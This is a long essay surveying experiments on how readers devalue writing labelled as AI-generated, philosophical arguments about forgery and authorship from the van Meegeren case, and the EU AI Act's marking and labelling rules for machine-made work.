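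The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, gives the difference as 0.24 standard deviations and reports that it was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments. The effect is reliable but small. With one reader picked at random from each group, the reader told that a human wrote the work would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

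*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the research, found that disclosing AI use made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) also found no reliable penalty when 254 people each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 under a human name and 4.52 under Claude's, a drop of 4%. With about 80 readers under each of those labels, an experiment would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a penalty as large as the one Raj and colleagues later found, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

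### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj and colleagues tried to reduce the penalty readers give a text when told a machine wrote it. They compared poetry with prose, first-person with third-person narrators, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. In another experiment, they asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence, and the penalty was about the same for both groups.

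*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) also reports attempts to change what readers thought of AI. Articles about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities made no difference to the penalty for writing labelled as AI-generated. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a life story made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two further experiments with similar or stronger descriptions didn't repeat that result.

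The most important failed attempt to reduce readers' bias against stories labeled as AI-written was telling them that a person had written the story using an AI model. Raj and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT's stories and then with five winners of a short story competition from 2018 to 2022, which were presumably human work. Calling the winning stories AI-written lowered their appeal by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had written them with AI lowered it by 0.390. The second label left out how much the AI had contributed, so some readers may have assumed that it did nearly everything.

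The competition stories also show that the penalty isn't just a reaction to faults in machine text that a label helps readers notice. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) tested this more fully by varying both the true author and the stated one. They compared human stories from social science research with versions by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and labeled some correctly and others falsely. According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), readers rated stories lower when they thought AI had written them, whoever the real author was.

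Who actually wrote the story had a less consistent effect. According to the university's account, ChatGPT's stories were less absorbing, but Chu and Liu found this in only one of their three experiments. In two of them, readers mentally argued less with ChatGPT's versions than with the human ones.

### How much authenticity explains

Raj and colleagues asked readers in eight experiments how authentic the writing seemed. They then used a mediation analysis, like the one Chakrabarty and colleagues applied to clichés, to divide the penalty into two parts:

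total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

*The authenticity penalty* found that the AI label lowered readers' ratings by 0.327 points in total. It attributes 0.292 points of that drop, or about 89%, to perceived authenticity. The label made the work seem less authentic, and lower perceived authenticity went with lower ratings. The remaining 0.034 points were too small to distinguish from zero.

This doesn't prove that lost authenticity causes readers to enjoy a text less. Raj and colleagues changed the label but didn't change authenticity separately, and a reader who dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason. "Authentic" may also partly mean "written by a person", in which case the authenticity ratings partly measure the label itself. In some of the experiments, other beliefs, such as how much effort the author made or how well they understood feelings, could account for the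 whole drop in enjoyment. Authenticity is the most consistent explanation because it fit the results of every experiment that measured it.

Todasco and Cesare measured how strongly a label affects readers' beliefs about the effort behind a story. Readers typically guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write under a human name, 75 minutes with no name and 6 minutes under Claude's. Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the stories more, including those who knew the author was Claude. But enjoying a story may have led readers to guess a longer time.

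### Ratings, money and time

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked whether the penalty extends to how people behave. In December 2024 they showed 654 Americans the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the acclaimed author Jason Brown. Half the readers thought Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had.

To read the ending, participants could give up some of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes copying out text. They stated the most they would give, and the researchers then drew an amount at random. Anyone whose limit was at least that high gave the drawn amount and read on. Participants had no reason to understate their limit, because it did not affect the amount drawn.

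Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who didn't, close to the penalty in Raj and colleagues' experiments. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and their reading times by about 2%. Abel and Johnson conclude in *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025) that many consumers seem unwilling to pay for the human labour they say they value.

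The paper's conclusion should be more cautious, because the experiment could have missed a drop in offers that matched the drop in ratings. In its data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should have reduced the average offer by only about 1.3 cents. The uncertainty in the comparison is roughly 2 cents either way. The result does rule out a large effect on spending, at least among people who were already halfway through a story and wanted to know how it ended. Someone choosing a book in a shop might never start one with an AI label.

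On social media, labels do seem to change behaviour. A summary on Prolific's website describes research by Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025), who ran six experiments and analysed TikTok data from after the platform introduced AI labels. Labels reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. Engagement fell less when creators showed signs of greater effort. These results may differ from Abel and Johnson's because TikTok viewers often follow a person, whereas Abel and Johnson's readers mainly wanted to read the end of a story.

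### People and AI models as judges

For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book of 1947 that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage. Then 556 people and 13 AI models saw both versions and chose the one that better fitted the style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

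| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's version 13.7 percentage points more often when the labels were swapped than when they were correct, and AI models chose it 34.3 points more often. The labels therefore decided at least that share of each group's choices. People took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them, which suggests that some used the label as a shortcut.

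The human label named Queneau, though, so some people may have deferred to a famous writer. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the effect was about as large. But they repeated it only with AI models, so the 13.7-point effect in people may still be partly due to Queneau's name.

Unlike the people, the models also had to give reasons. Their explanations of the Cockney exercise praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the human version when the labels were correct, but one called the same version "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped. In a larger experiment with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of paired judgments. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the bias from human writing and from training on human preferences. Anyone who uses such models to rank contest entries should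 hide the authors' identities from them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might behave differently.

One exercise was a lipogram, a text written without a chosen letter, in this case "e". Anyone could check the rule, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. When the labels were swapped, so that this version was labelled as human, the share of AI judgments in its favour rose from 29% to 64%, while the share among people fell from 39% to 18%. Only 64 people judged this exercise, too few to show that the label made them stricter, but they gave no sign of excusing the errors because they thought a person had made them.

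### Writers who had preferred the machine's text

Readers are usually told that a machine wrote a text before they read it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' contest between MFA writers and AI models made it possible to test the opposite order. The writers had chosen the better excerpts without knowing that AI was involved, so their choices can't have reflected prejudice against it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes hour-long interviews with 21 of the 28 writers, who then learned which excerpts were machine-made.

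Some writers reconsidered their criteria. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. Others attributed the results to the huge amount of text a model learns from, or pointed out that a machine can produce something polished on the first attempt, while a person has to revise.

Many of the writers lost confidence in their own taste when told that a machine had written the excerpts. One who had expected to recognise AI prose was "pretty horrified". Another, who edits school essays and thought they were good at spotting AI, found the fine-tuned models' excerpts frightening. A third went back to their own work and asked, "What is something that can't be mimicked?"

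The excerpts chosen for the interviews made the AI look stronger than it had been. Before each interview, the researchers sent the writer 15 pairs of excerpts in which the AI excerpt had won. In ten pairs it had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five the writer had preferred it to a colleague's. Some of the AI excerpts came from prompted chatbots, although a majority of the trained judges had preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of all comparisons with prompted chatbots. Writers who had seen a random sample might have trusted their judgment more, at least about prompted text.

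Several writers responded that the value of writing lies in the process, intention and experience behind it. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI would take away. They may have adopted this view as an excuse after losing a contest on quality. Or they may always have valued these things but never needed to separate them from good prose, because until recently a person had written everything they read. Asking writers to rank their reasons for valuing fiction before the blind comparison, and again after they learn the results, would help distinguish these explanations.

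### Prejudice or a reasonable response

It is also unclear whether ordinary readers are prejudiced when they rate a work lower after being told a machine wrote it. Some would say they are, because identical words deserve identical ratings. Others would say that readers learn something about the work from the label, such as that nobody lived through or struggled with what it describes, and may reasonably enjoy it less. Experiments can at least show whether readers' reactions fit the reasons they might give.

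Some qualities of a poem, such as its rhythm, depend only on the words, so a reader who rates them lower because of an AI label has made a mistake. In Porter and Machery's experiment, the AI label lowered ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, so it must have lowered them for at least two of rhythm, imagery and sound. This is good evidence that prejudice accounts for part of the penalty. The lipogram suggests that the mistake may disappear when readers can check a definite rule.

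Raj and colleagues found that readers penalised work a person made with AI as much as work a machine made alone, and stories about robots about as much as stories about people, though a reasonable response should depend on what the machine did and what kind of text it was. Outside fiction, readers seem to make finer distinctions. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations and found that authors lost the most trust and goodwill when they used AI for social and interpersonal writing. Readers said that such writing had lost its sincerity, that its author had made less effort, or that AI was out of place there. Readers who knew more about AI minded less.

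Readers may also judge the work separately from its maker. Across three experiments and a field survey, McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* found no reliable difference in how people judged work by a person with an AI and work by two people. But participants thought less of creators who had worked with AI, partly because they assumed those creators had put in less effort. Giving them less credit for that reason is fair if the assumption is true.

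Knowing that a machine wrote a story can also change how readers interpret it, even when the words are identical. Abel and Johnson asked readers to predict how a story about a professor tempted to use AI would continue. All of them read the same text, but those who knew that ChatGPT had written it were 8.5 percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would give in.

When Abel and Johnson asked, 36.6% of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Most of these readers said it was more meaningful, and nearly two thirds cared about writers' livelihoods. These reasons concern who wrote the story, so showing that the text is identical doesn't refute them. The same readers accounted for most of the lower ratings, while those who said they valued both kinds of writing equally barely lowered theirs. But concern for writers' income is a reason to buy a different story, and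 doesn't justify calling this one predictable.

The penalty therefore probably reflects both error and a defensible preference. A better experiment would separately vary the stated author, the time spent and the machine's share of the work. It would ask about rhythm and coherence as well as authenticity, then show readers that everyone had the same text and let them change their answers. None of these experiments did all of this. A reader who had marked down the rhythm by mistake should then raise that rating, while one who wanted a human author could consistently keep the lower rating for authenticity.

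### The motive to stay silent

Whichever reading is right, the penalty gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose that disclosure costs a writer a share D of a work's value, and that exposure after keeping silent costs a share E and happens with probability q. Silence is then the better bet, in purely selfish terms, whenever

q × E < D

If a writer would lose 6% of sales by disclosing the use of generated text and all sales by being exposed, staying silent has the smaller expected loss when the chance of exposure is below 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, because a 6% drop in ratings needn't mean a 6% drop in sales. Under the Caine Prize's policy, a writer who admits to using generated text loses eligibility at once. The writer therefore loses as much by disclosing as by being exposed, and silence has the smaller expected loss unless exposure is certain.

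The incentive to hide AI use is especially bad for writers who used it only a little. If readers penalise work labelled "with the help of AI" as heavily as work labelled "by AI", an author who took one invented name from a chatbot loses as much by disclosing it as someone who generated the whole book. Fine-tuning makes this worse, because the machine text that readers liked most in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study was also the text that the detector Pangram hardly ever flagged.

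Withholding a work's origin doesn't remove the penalty if readers guess that a machine wrote it. Chen and colleagues calculate that when Porter and Machery gave readers no information about origin, the same poem scored 0.89 points higher out of 7 with readers who thought a person wrote it than with those who thought a machine did. An explicit label made a difference of 0.81 points. A human author wrongly suspected of using AI may therefore lose about as much as a writer who admits to using it, though liking a poem may also have led readers to think a person wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, whether or not people already suspected it.

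Required disclosure could also change how people work. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* describes experiments in which people made pictures with an AI generator under different disclosure rules. It proposes that creators who expect a label fear losing credit for their own contribution and adjust how they use the tool. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform that requires creators to label AI content but can detect it only imperfectly and has to enforce the rule with penalties.

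The legal scholar Noti-Victor argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that producers of books, films and music have several financial reasons to hide their use of AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026), Noti-Victor considers this deceptive because it denies consumers the chance to decide for themselves. One of the interviewed MFA writers made the same point about novels, saying that people buy them on the understanding that "there's another mind at work on the other side of this book". This argument holds even if some of the penalty is prejudice, since buyers don't need a good reason to prefer one book to another.

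## Van Meegeren's false Vermeers and whether origin matters

Buyers can prefer human writing without giving a reason, but a critic who calls a poem worse because a machine made it needs an argument. Philosophers worked out the main arguments in the 1960s and 1970s by asking why a museum should take down a long-admired picture once it turns out to be a forgery. Their favourite example was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who sold his own pictures as the work of the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer.

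### The Supper at Emmaus

Van Meegeren thought that critics had underrated him. He planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it and then announce who had painted it, according to Dutton's 1979 philosophical essay *Artistic Crimes*. He reused a seventeenth-century canvas, ground lapis lazuli for the blue, and mixed his paint with Bakelite, an early plastic, so that baking would make it as hard as old paint. According to Essential Vermeer's *Van Meegeren*, he avoided the domestic interiors Vermeer is famous for, because experts could have compared them with real ones. Instead he painted a biblical scene based on a Caravaggio, which gave scholars who suspected that Vermeer had been to Italy the evidence they wanted.

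In 1937 Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Vermeer, saw *The Supper at Emmaus* and declared it "every inch a Vermeer", and probably his masterpiece. He wrote that he didn't need the signature to be convinced. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* reports that the Boymans museum in Rotterdam paid 520,000 guilders for the picture, beating the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam to it. Newspapers repeated an invented history. In April 1938 the Press Association's *Dutch Old Master* reported that a Dutch family in Paris had owned the picture for 260 years and found it in a linen cupboard. Time's *Art* called two of the picture's features strong evidence that Vermeer had studied in Italy, and said that visitors wanted silence in front of it and complained about the noisy floor.

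Van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more because of the profit. After the war, Allied soldiers found one of his false Vermeers in the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed that he had painted it, along with *Emmaus* and several others, and painted one more under guard to prove that he could. Chemists found Bakelite in the paint. In November 1947 a court sentenced him to a year in prison for forgery and fraud, but he died the next month. Dirk Hannema, the director who had bought *Emmaus*, continued to believe it was a real Vermeer, according to Museum de Fundatie's *Founder Dirk Hannema*.

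### The argument that origin is irrelevant

The confession didn't change the paint on the canvas. If *Emmaus* was a great picture in 1937, it's hard to see how it could have become a poor one ten years later. The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that it couldn't have. His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A work's artistic worth depends only on what people can perceive in it.
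2. People can't perceive any difference between the forgery and a genuine work.
3. So the two are equal in worth.

Van Meegeren didn't copy an existing Vermeer, so to compare *Emmaus* with a genuine work, we have to imagine a painting by Vermeer that is identical in every visible detail. Lessing granted that the forgery lacks originality, but he thought this concerned its place in art history and had no bearing on its beauty. According to Dutton, the writer Arthur Koestler went further and thought that anyone who would pay a fortune for an original, but had no interest in a reproduction they couldn't tell from it, was confused or a snob.

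The literary critics Wimsatt and Beardsley had already made a related argument in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946). They held that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. Readers often can't find out what a poet meant to do, and if the poem doesn't do it, the poet's explanation won't make the poem any better.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's claim is narrower than Lessing's, and it does not settle the matter in favour of machine-made poems, which have no author's intention to consult. In a passage from *The Intentional Fallacy* quoted by Duelfer (2020), they accept that a "designing intellect" causes a poem and deny only that its design sets the standard for judging the result. A reader could agree with this and still care whether there was a designing intellect at all.

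Lessing's conclusion follows from his premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Differences that people learn to see

Nelson Goodman attacked the second premise in *Languages of Art* (1968). Suppose you can't see any difference between an original and a forgery in front of you, but laboratory tests have shown which is which. Goodman thought this knowledge should still affect how you look at them. It is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see, even if nobody who has tried so far can see it. It also makes looking now a way to train yourself to see that difference later.

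Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* was a plausible Vermeer in 1937, but its faces had heavy lids and sunken eyes that no real Vermeer has. Once experts had accepted it, they used it to judge the next discovery, so each forgery made the following one look more authentic. Dutton, who credits Goodman with this explanation, says that van Meegeren's own mannerisms gradually increased until the late forgeries were "poor van Meegerens and execrable Vermeers". After van Meegeren confessed, experts no longer counted any of the forgeries as Vermeers, and the forgeries' resemblance to one another became obvious. Seabright wrote in the London Review of Books that clues invisible to one generation can look clumsy to the next, and that even *Emmaus* would no longer fool a competent critic.

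A few people saw the difference earlier. When the Rijksmuseum bought another of the forgeries, *The Washing of the Feet*, for 1.3 million guilders, the curator Willy Auping wrote in his diary that it was absurd to think Vermeer could have painted anything so bad, though CODART reports that the diary came to light only decades later. Bredius's error doesn't prove that expert judgment of art is worthless. In The Brooklyn Rail's *In Defense of Faking It* (2014), the critic Blake Gopnik argues that successful forgeries should make us doubt the experts who say which artist made which work, but he accepts the philosopher Alva Noë's point that it would be wrong to dismiss people's skill at judging what is good merely because it is fallible.

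Goodman's argument also explains a kind of damage beyond the price. Irvin (2007) argues in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected forgeries teach people false connections between the qualities of artworks and so distort how they understand genuine ones. Time's conclusion about Vermeer's Italian studies is one example, and the art historian de Vries's catalogue of Vermeer's paintings is another. According to Essential Vermeer, the first edition listed 43 works, but after the scandal de Vries felt obliged to remove every doubtful one, leaving 35.

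The best reply to Goodman is that he shows there may be a difference without showing that the forgery is worse. He accepted this, since a copy can be better than its original. The reply is even stronger for literature. Two printings of a poem with the same words in the same order have no hidden difference in the text that somebody might one day notice, and Goodman regarded any correctly spelled copy of a poem as the genuine poem. If a person and a machine happened to produce the same sonnet, the second premise would be permanently true. Anyone who objected would then have to show that worth depends on more than people can perceive.

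### What a work is like depends on its category

Kendall Walton challenged part of that first premise in *Categories of Art* (1970). He agreed that we should judge a painting by looking at it, but argued that what we see in it depends on the kind of thing we take it to be. In his theory, as Savčić (2025) sets it out in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, every category has standard features, which a work needs to belong, and variable ones, which differ from member to member. Contra-standard features tend to disqualify a work. For paintings, flatness is standard, colour is variable, and an object sticking out of the canvas would be contra-standard. We pay no attention to a painting's flatness because we expect it, and find the picture's character in its colours and shapes.

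Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", reliefs that share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but differ in how their surfaces bulge and jut. People there would see Picasso's picture as a completely flat guernica. In the passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), Walton guesses that what looks violent and disturbing to us would strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless", or perhaps restful. Both groups would be looking at the same object, so its character can't depend only on its visible features.

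Walton didn't conclude that each group is right in its own way. He thought that some categories are correct for a work, and gave four considerations for finding them:

- the work has many of the category's standard features;
- the work is better when people perceive it in that category;
- the artist intended people to perceive it that way;
- the artist's society recognised the category.

The third and fourth are facts about a work's origin that nobody can discover by inspecting the work. If Walton is right, a person has to know something about where a work came from to see it properly.

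Nick Zangwill replied that Walton's example shows only that people grade on different scales. A child can be tall for a six-year-old and short for a basketball player without changing height, and *Guernica* could be lively for a painting and lifeless for a guernica while having one fixed amount of liveliness. Savčić objects that guernicas are livelier as a class, so Zangwill's view implies that no painting could be livelier than the dullest guernica. That doesn't follow, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap. But Zangwill defends his view only for formal qualities such as balance and elegance, and concedes that what a work represents, or the context it relies on, can depend on its history. This concession covers most of what people value in a poem. For example, readers who don't know the love poetry that Shakespeare was mocking will take "My mistress' eyes are nothing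 like the sun" for an insult.

Daniel Nathan accepted that categories matter but denied that we need to know about the artist to choose the right one, because a work's own features usually make it clear. Walton answered that features alone allow far too many categories. One could hear a piece by Stravinsky as belonging to the class of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds, and it would fit perfectly. Something has to exclude such absurd categories, and Walton thought that history did. Nathan is still right about ordinary cases, such as recognising a sonnet without knowing anything about the poet.

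Walton's theory also gives weaker grounds for condemning forgery than it first seems to. He allowed only categories that people can recognise by perception, so "in Vermeer's style" is a category but "painted by Vermeer" isn't. Van Meegeren intended people to see *Emmaus* as a picture in Vermeer's style, and Dutch society in 1937 knew that style. Seeing it that way may therefore be correct by Walton's considerations.

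### A work as something achieved

Dutton objects that the first premise leaves out what the artist did. He imagines a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* until a friend explains that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but Smith's enthusiasm disappears. Dutton doesn't think this makes Smith a snob, because Smith had been admiring a feat of playing that the pianist hadn't performed.

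Dutton extends this to every art. Even a centuries-old painting is the result of a performance, in which someone solved problems with the materials and conventions available. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe completely. Viewers who don't know the rule can enjoy the colours but will miss what the painters accomplished.

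On this account, a forgery is an artistic crime because it misrepresents an achievement. Van Meegeren convincingly imitated a seventeenth-century style in the twentieth, which Dutton calls "far from negligible", but that was a different achievement from Vermeer's. Artists can also misrepresent work that is entirely their own, as when a pianist announces an improvisation and then plays a piece they composed in advance. Conversely, if some decent stanzas attributed to Keats turned out to be by Shelley, readers would hardly need to revise their opinion of the achievement.

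A defender of Lessing can answer that credit for an achievement belongs to the artist and doesn't improve the work. If we learned that an eight-year-old had painted *Emmaus*, the child would astonish us, but the faces would look just as insipid. Dutton has a good response, with an example from the philosopher John Dewey. Suppose an object you had enjoyed as a carving turns out to be a natural accident, like a piece of driftwood. You can still call it angular or fragile, but you can no longer call it witty or economical. "Witty" and "economical" describe the object, but they are true of it only if somebody made it.

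So Lessing's first premise is false for qualities that depend on a maker, such as wit, and may well be true for those that don't, such as rhythm. Dutton goes further. He says that achievement is part of the concept of art, and that people who treat forgery as irrelevant are attacking the idea of art itself. But even if he is right about the concept, someone could reply that they value the colours and shapes and don't mind whether what they enjoy is called "art".

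### Why people want the original

In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom studied why people prefer originals. Across five experiments, they described imaginary cases in which someone duplicated an object. They varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came to exist. They found support for two explanations of why people value original art more highly. People think of an original as a unique creative act, much as Dutton does, and they value the artist's physical contact with the object, as though something of the artist had rubbed off on it.

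These results explain the preference but don't justify it. They show that many people share Dutton's view of art, but a popular view can be wrong, and the belief that Vermeer left some of himself in the canvas seems closer to magical thinking than to art criticism. If readers value a chatbot's poem less because a machine wrote it, the missing creative act is the likelier of the two explanations, because a poem in a file has no surface that its author touched. That fits the drop in ratings under AI labels, most of which was associated with lower perceived authenticity.

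### A new poem with an honest label

A machine-made poem need not resemble a forgery. Suppose a chatbot generates a new sonnet about the death of a dog, without copying anyone, and a magazine prints it with the model's name underneath. The magazine hasn't deceived anyone, and the poem has no original to fall short of.

Goodman's argument applies only weakly to the poem. The label gives readers a reason to look for a chatbot's habits, and people who work closely with chatbot prose learn to see them. But a habit is a fault only if it makes the poem worse. A reader who notices that the last line follows a pattern common in machine writing has learned something about where the poem came from, and still has to decide whether the line is good.

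Savčić uses Walton's theory to argue that machine-made pictures are not artworks. Her example is AICAN, an image generator from Rutgers University whose designers trained it to avoid established styles. In its creators' tests, people couldn't reliably tell its pictures from work shown at major art festivals, and rated them higher on several measures. She says the pictures belong to no recognised category and have no artist's intention behind them, so nothing determines how people should see them. She concludes that they are "aesthetic objects", which people can enjoy as they enjoy a sunset.

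The argument may work for AICAN, but it doesn't apply to the sonnet about the dog. Sonnets have been a familiar category for centuries, and whoever asked for this one presumably wanted a sonnet. Savčić herself limits the claim to AICAN pictures that no artist has altered.

Other philosophers have asked whether a machine can be an artist. In Savčić's survey of the debate, Winter holds that artistic creativity requires a freedom that present systems lack, and Kind that imagination is distinctively human. Anscomb thinks that people have to be involved for a work to have artistic significance. Helliwell, however, finds it hard to see why Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* (1917), an ordinary urinal presented as a sculpture, can be art when something made by an algorithm can't. Savčić answers that *Fountain* matters because it was a deliberate protest against people's reverence for art, whereas machine-made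 pictures attract attention by being attractive. The exchange suggests that a person can make an artwork by choosing an object, which would include picking one poem from a hundred that a chatbot generated. Even if no machine is an artist, a poem it generated could still be worth reading.

Dutton's argument is the one that best applies to machine-made work, though labeling the work honestly changes what the argument implies. He said he wouldn't oppose electronically accelerated piano recordings if listeners knew they had been sped up, and he expected that people would then praise the engineers. An honest label on machine-made work likewise removes the misrepresentation and leaves readers to ask what anyone achieved.

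### Four ways in which origin may matter

People who object to machine-made writing often treat several complaints as one. The table separates these complaints and applies each to *Emmaus* and to two kinds of machine-made poem.

| Complaint | *Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer | Machine-made poem with an honest label | Machine-made poem under a person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less achievement | Yes | Usually | Usually |
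| No one speaking | No | To a large extent | To a large extent |
| False claim of authorship | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm to others | Yes | Possible | Possible |

How much someone achieved depends on how difficult the work was for them. Dutton cites Walton's remark that creating the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an omnipotent God, because it would be "too easy to be impressive". A passable machine-made sonnet would have been a feat of programming at Dartmouth's contests in 2016, but anyone can now get one in seconds. Tohar and colleagues coached a model through seven months of poetry lessons, which is more of an accomplishment. The ease of making a poem is a reason to admire it less and to stop calling it ingenious, but not to find fault with its rhythm.

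The complaint that no one is speaking concerns a different loss, which doesn't apply to *Emmaus* because a person painted it. Readers of a poem about grief may feel that somebody is telling them what grief is like. Wimsatt and Beardsley would warn them to attribute the poem's thoughts to its dramatic speaker, not directly to the author. Poets do invent speakers, and a poet who has never owned a dog can mourn one in verse. But normally a person has decided what the invented speaker should say and can answer for it. Irvin (2005), in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, argues that this kind of responsibility separates artists from forgers. Artists who reuse other people's images are still authors because they are ultimately responsible for their aims, whereas the nature of forgery sets a forger's main aims.

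On Irvin's account, someone who prompts a chatbot with a purpose, rejects most of what it generates and takes responsibility for the rest could be the author of the result. Someone who posts the first output unread has a much weaker claim to authorship. The absence of a speaker ruins a memoir, which is worth reading partly because its events happened to someone, but takes little away from a limerick.

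A false claim of authorship is wrong for the same reason as other lies, and it is more serious the more it misleads readers about what the author achieved. A novelist who signs a book that a chatbot generated misleads them about nearly all of it. Hiding that a chatbot supplied the name of a fictional disease, apparently the only thing the Hoshi prize's winner took from one, would hardly mislead them at all. The lie doesn't make the sentences worse in either case, but it gives readers a good reason to reconsider any praise that was really for the author.

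Harm to others depends least on what is on the page. Two Dutch collectors sold parts of their collections to pay for van Meegeren's fakes, and they would have lost just as much if the fakes had been beautiful. With AI, the people at risk are mainly the writers whose books trained the models and who now compete with the output for readers. Labelling AI books honestly doesn't remove this harm, because the money spent on them still doesn't go to a human author.

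## Marks, labels and records of origin

An honest label lets readers decide how much a poem's origin matters to them, but someone has to supply that information because the poem itself often doesn't reveal it. Governments, AI companies and authors' groups have tried to attach it when someone generates or publishes a work. The most ambitious law, the European Union's AI Act, requires hidden marks in most machine-made work and visible labels on some of it under Article 50, but it requires less for novels and poems than many readers might expect.

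### What Article 50 requires

The law gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses such a system professionally, as a publisher or film studio might. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people who post generated pictures as a hobby aren't deployers, but people who regularly earn money from them are.

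Providers must ensure that text, images, audio and video from their AI systems carry a mark that software can read, though the audience needn't be able to see it. The article that sets this rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, also requires the marking and detection methods to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable "as far as this is technically feasible". Robust marks survive alterations, and interoperable ones work across different companies' tools.

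The law exempts standard editing from its marking requirement. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) counts spelling correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt, but not a paraphrase that changes a text's style and meaning. A story translated by AI would therefore need no mark, though the Caine Prize's new rules would exclude it.

Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A generated video of a politician's speech needs a disclosure, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special software, so the provider's hidden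 mark isn't enough.

A lighter rule applies when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples include films with digitally de-aged actors and generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. A film could presumably satisfy the rule with a notice in its opening titles instead of a caption over every scene. But Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there is no detailed guidance on what counts as suitable disclosure for artistic works.

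Generated paintings are harder to classify. A realistic picture is more likely to count as a deepfake, but the Commission also considers whether a work is what it appears to be, including how it was made. An illustrator who posts a generated street scene in an Impressionist style may not have to disclose anything, but if a dealer presents the same image as a photograph of a real canvas, it is probably a deepfake of an object.

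### Novels and poems

A novel or poem doesn't normally need a visible label. The Act's definition of a deepfake doesn't cover text, and the separate labelling rule for text covers only work published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The Commission lists "AI-generated fantasy novels" as outside this rule. It gives no example of a poem, but an ordinary love poem would be outside the rule for the same reason.

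A poem written to persuade people about an election is a less certain case, because the guidelines count opinions on public matters as information. Even then, the publisher could avoid the label if somebody had properly reviewed the poem, beyond checking its spelling, and a person or company held editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's example of a book that needs a label is a self-published, AI-generated one about climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

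So a novelist can generate an entire book with a chatbot and sell it in the EU under their own name without breaching Article 50. But consumer law forbids misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics, and the sale might break it if a court decided that human authorship was one of them.

The duty to mark text applies earlier, when the chatbot produces it, so the draft of the novel should contain a hidden mark even though the printed book needs no label. But the Commission only encourages platforms and other distributors to preserve such marks, and the author may have rewritten the text before it reaches them.

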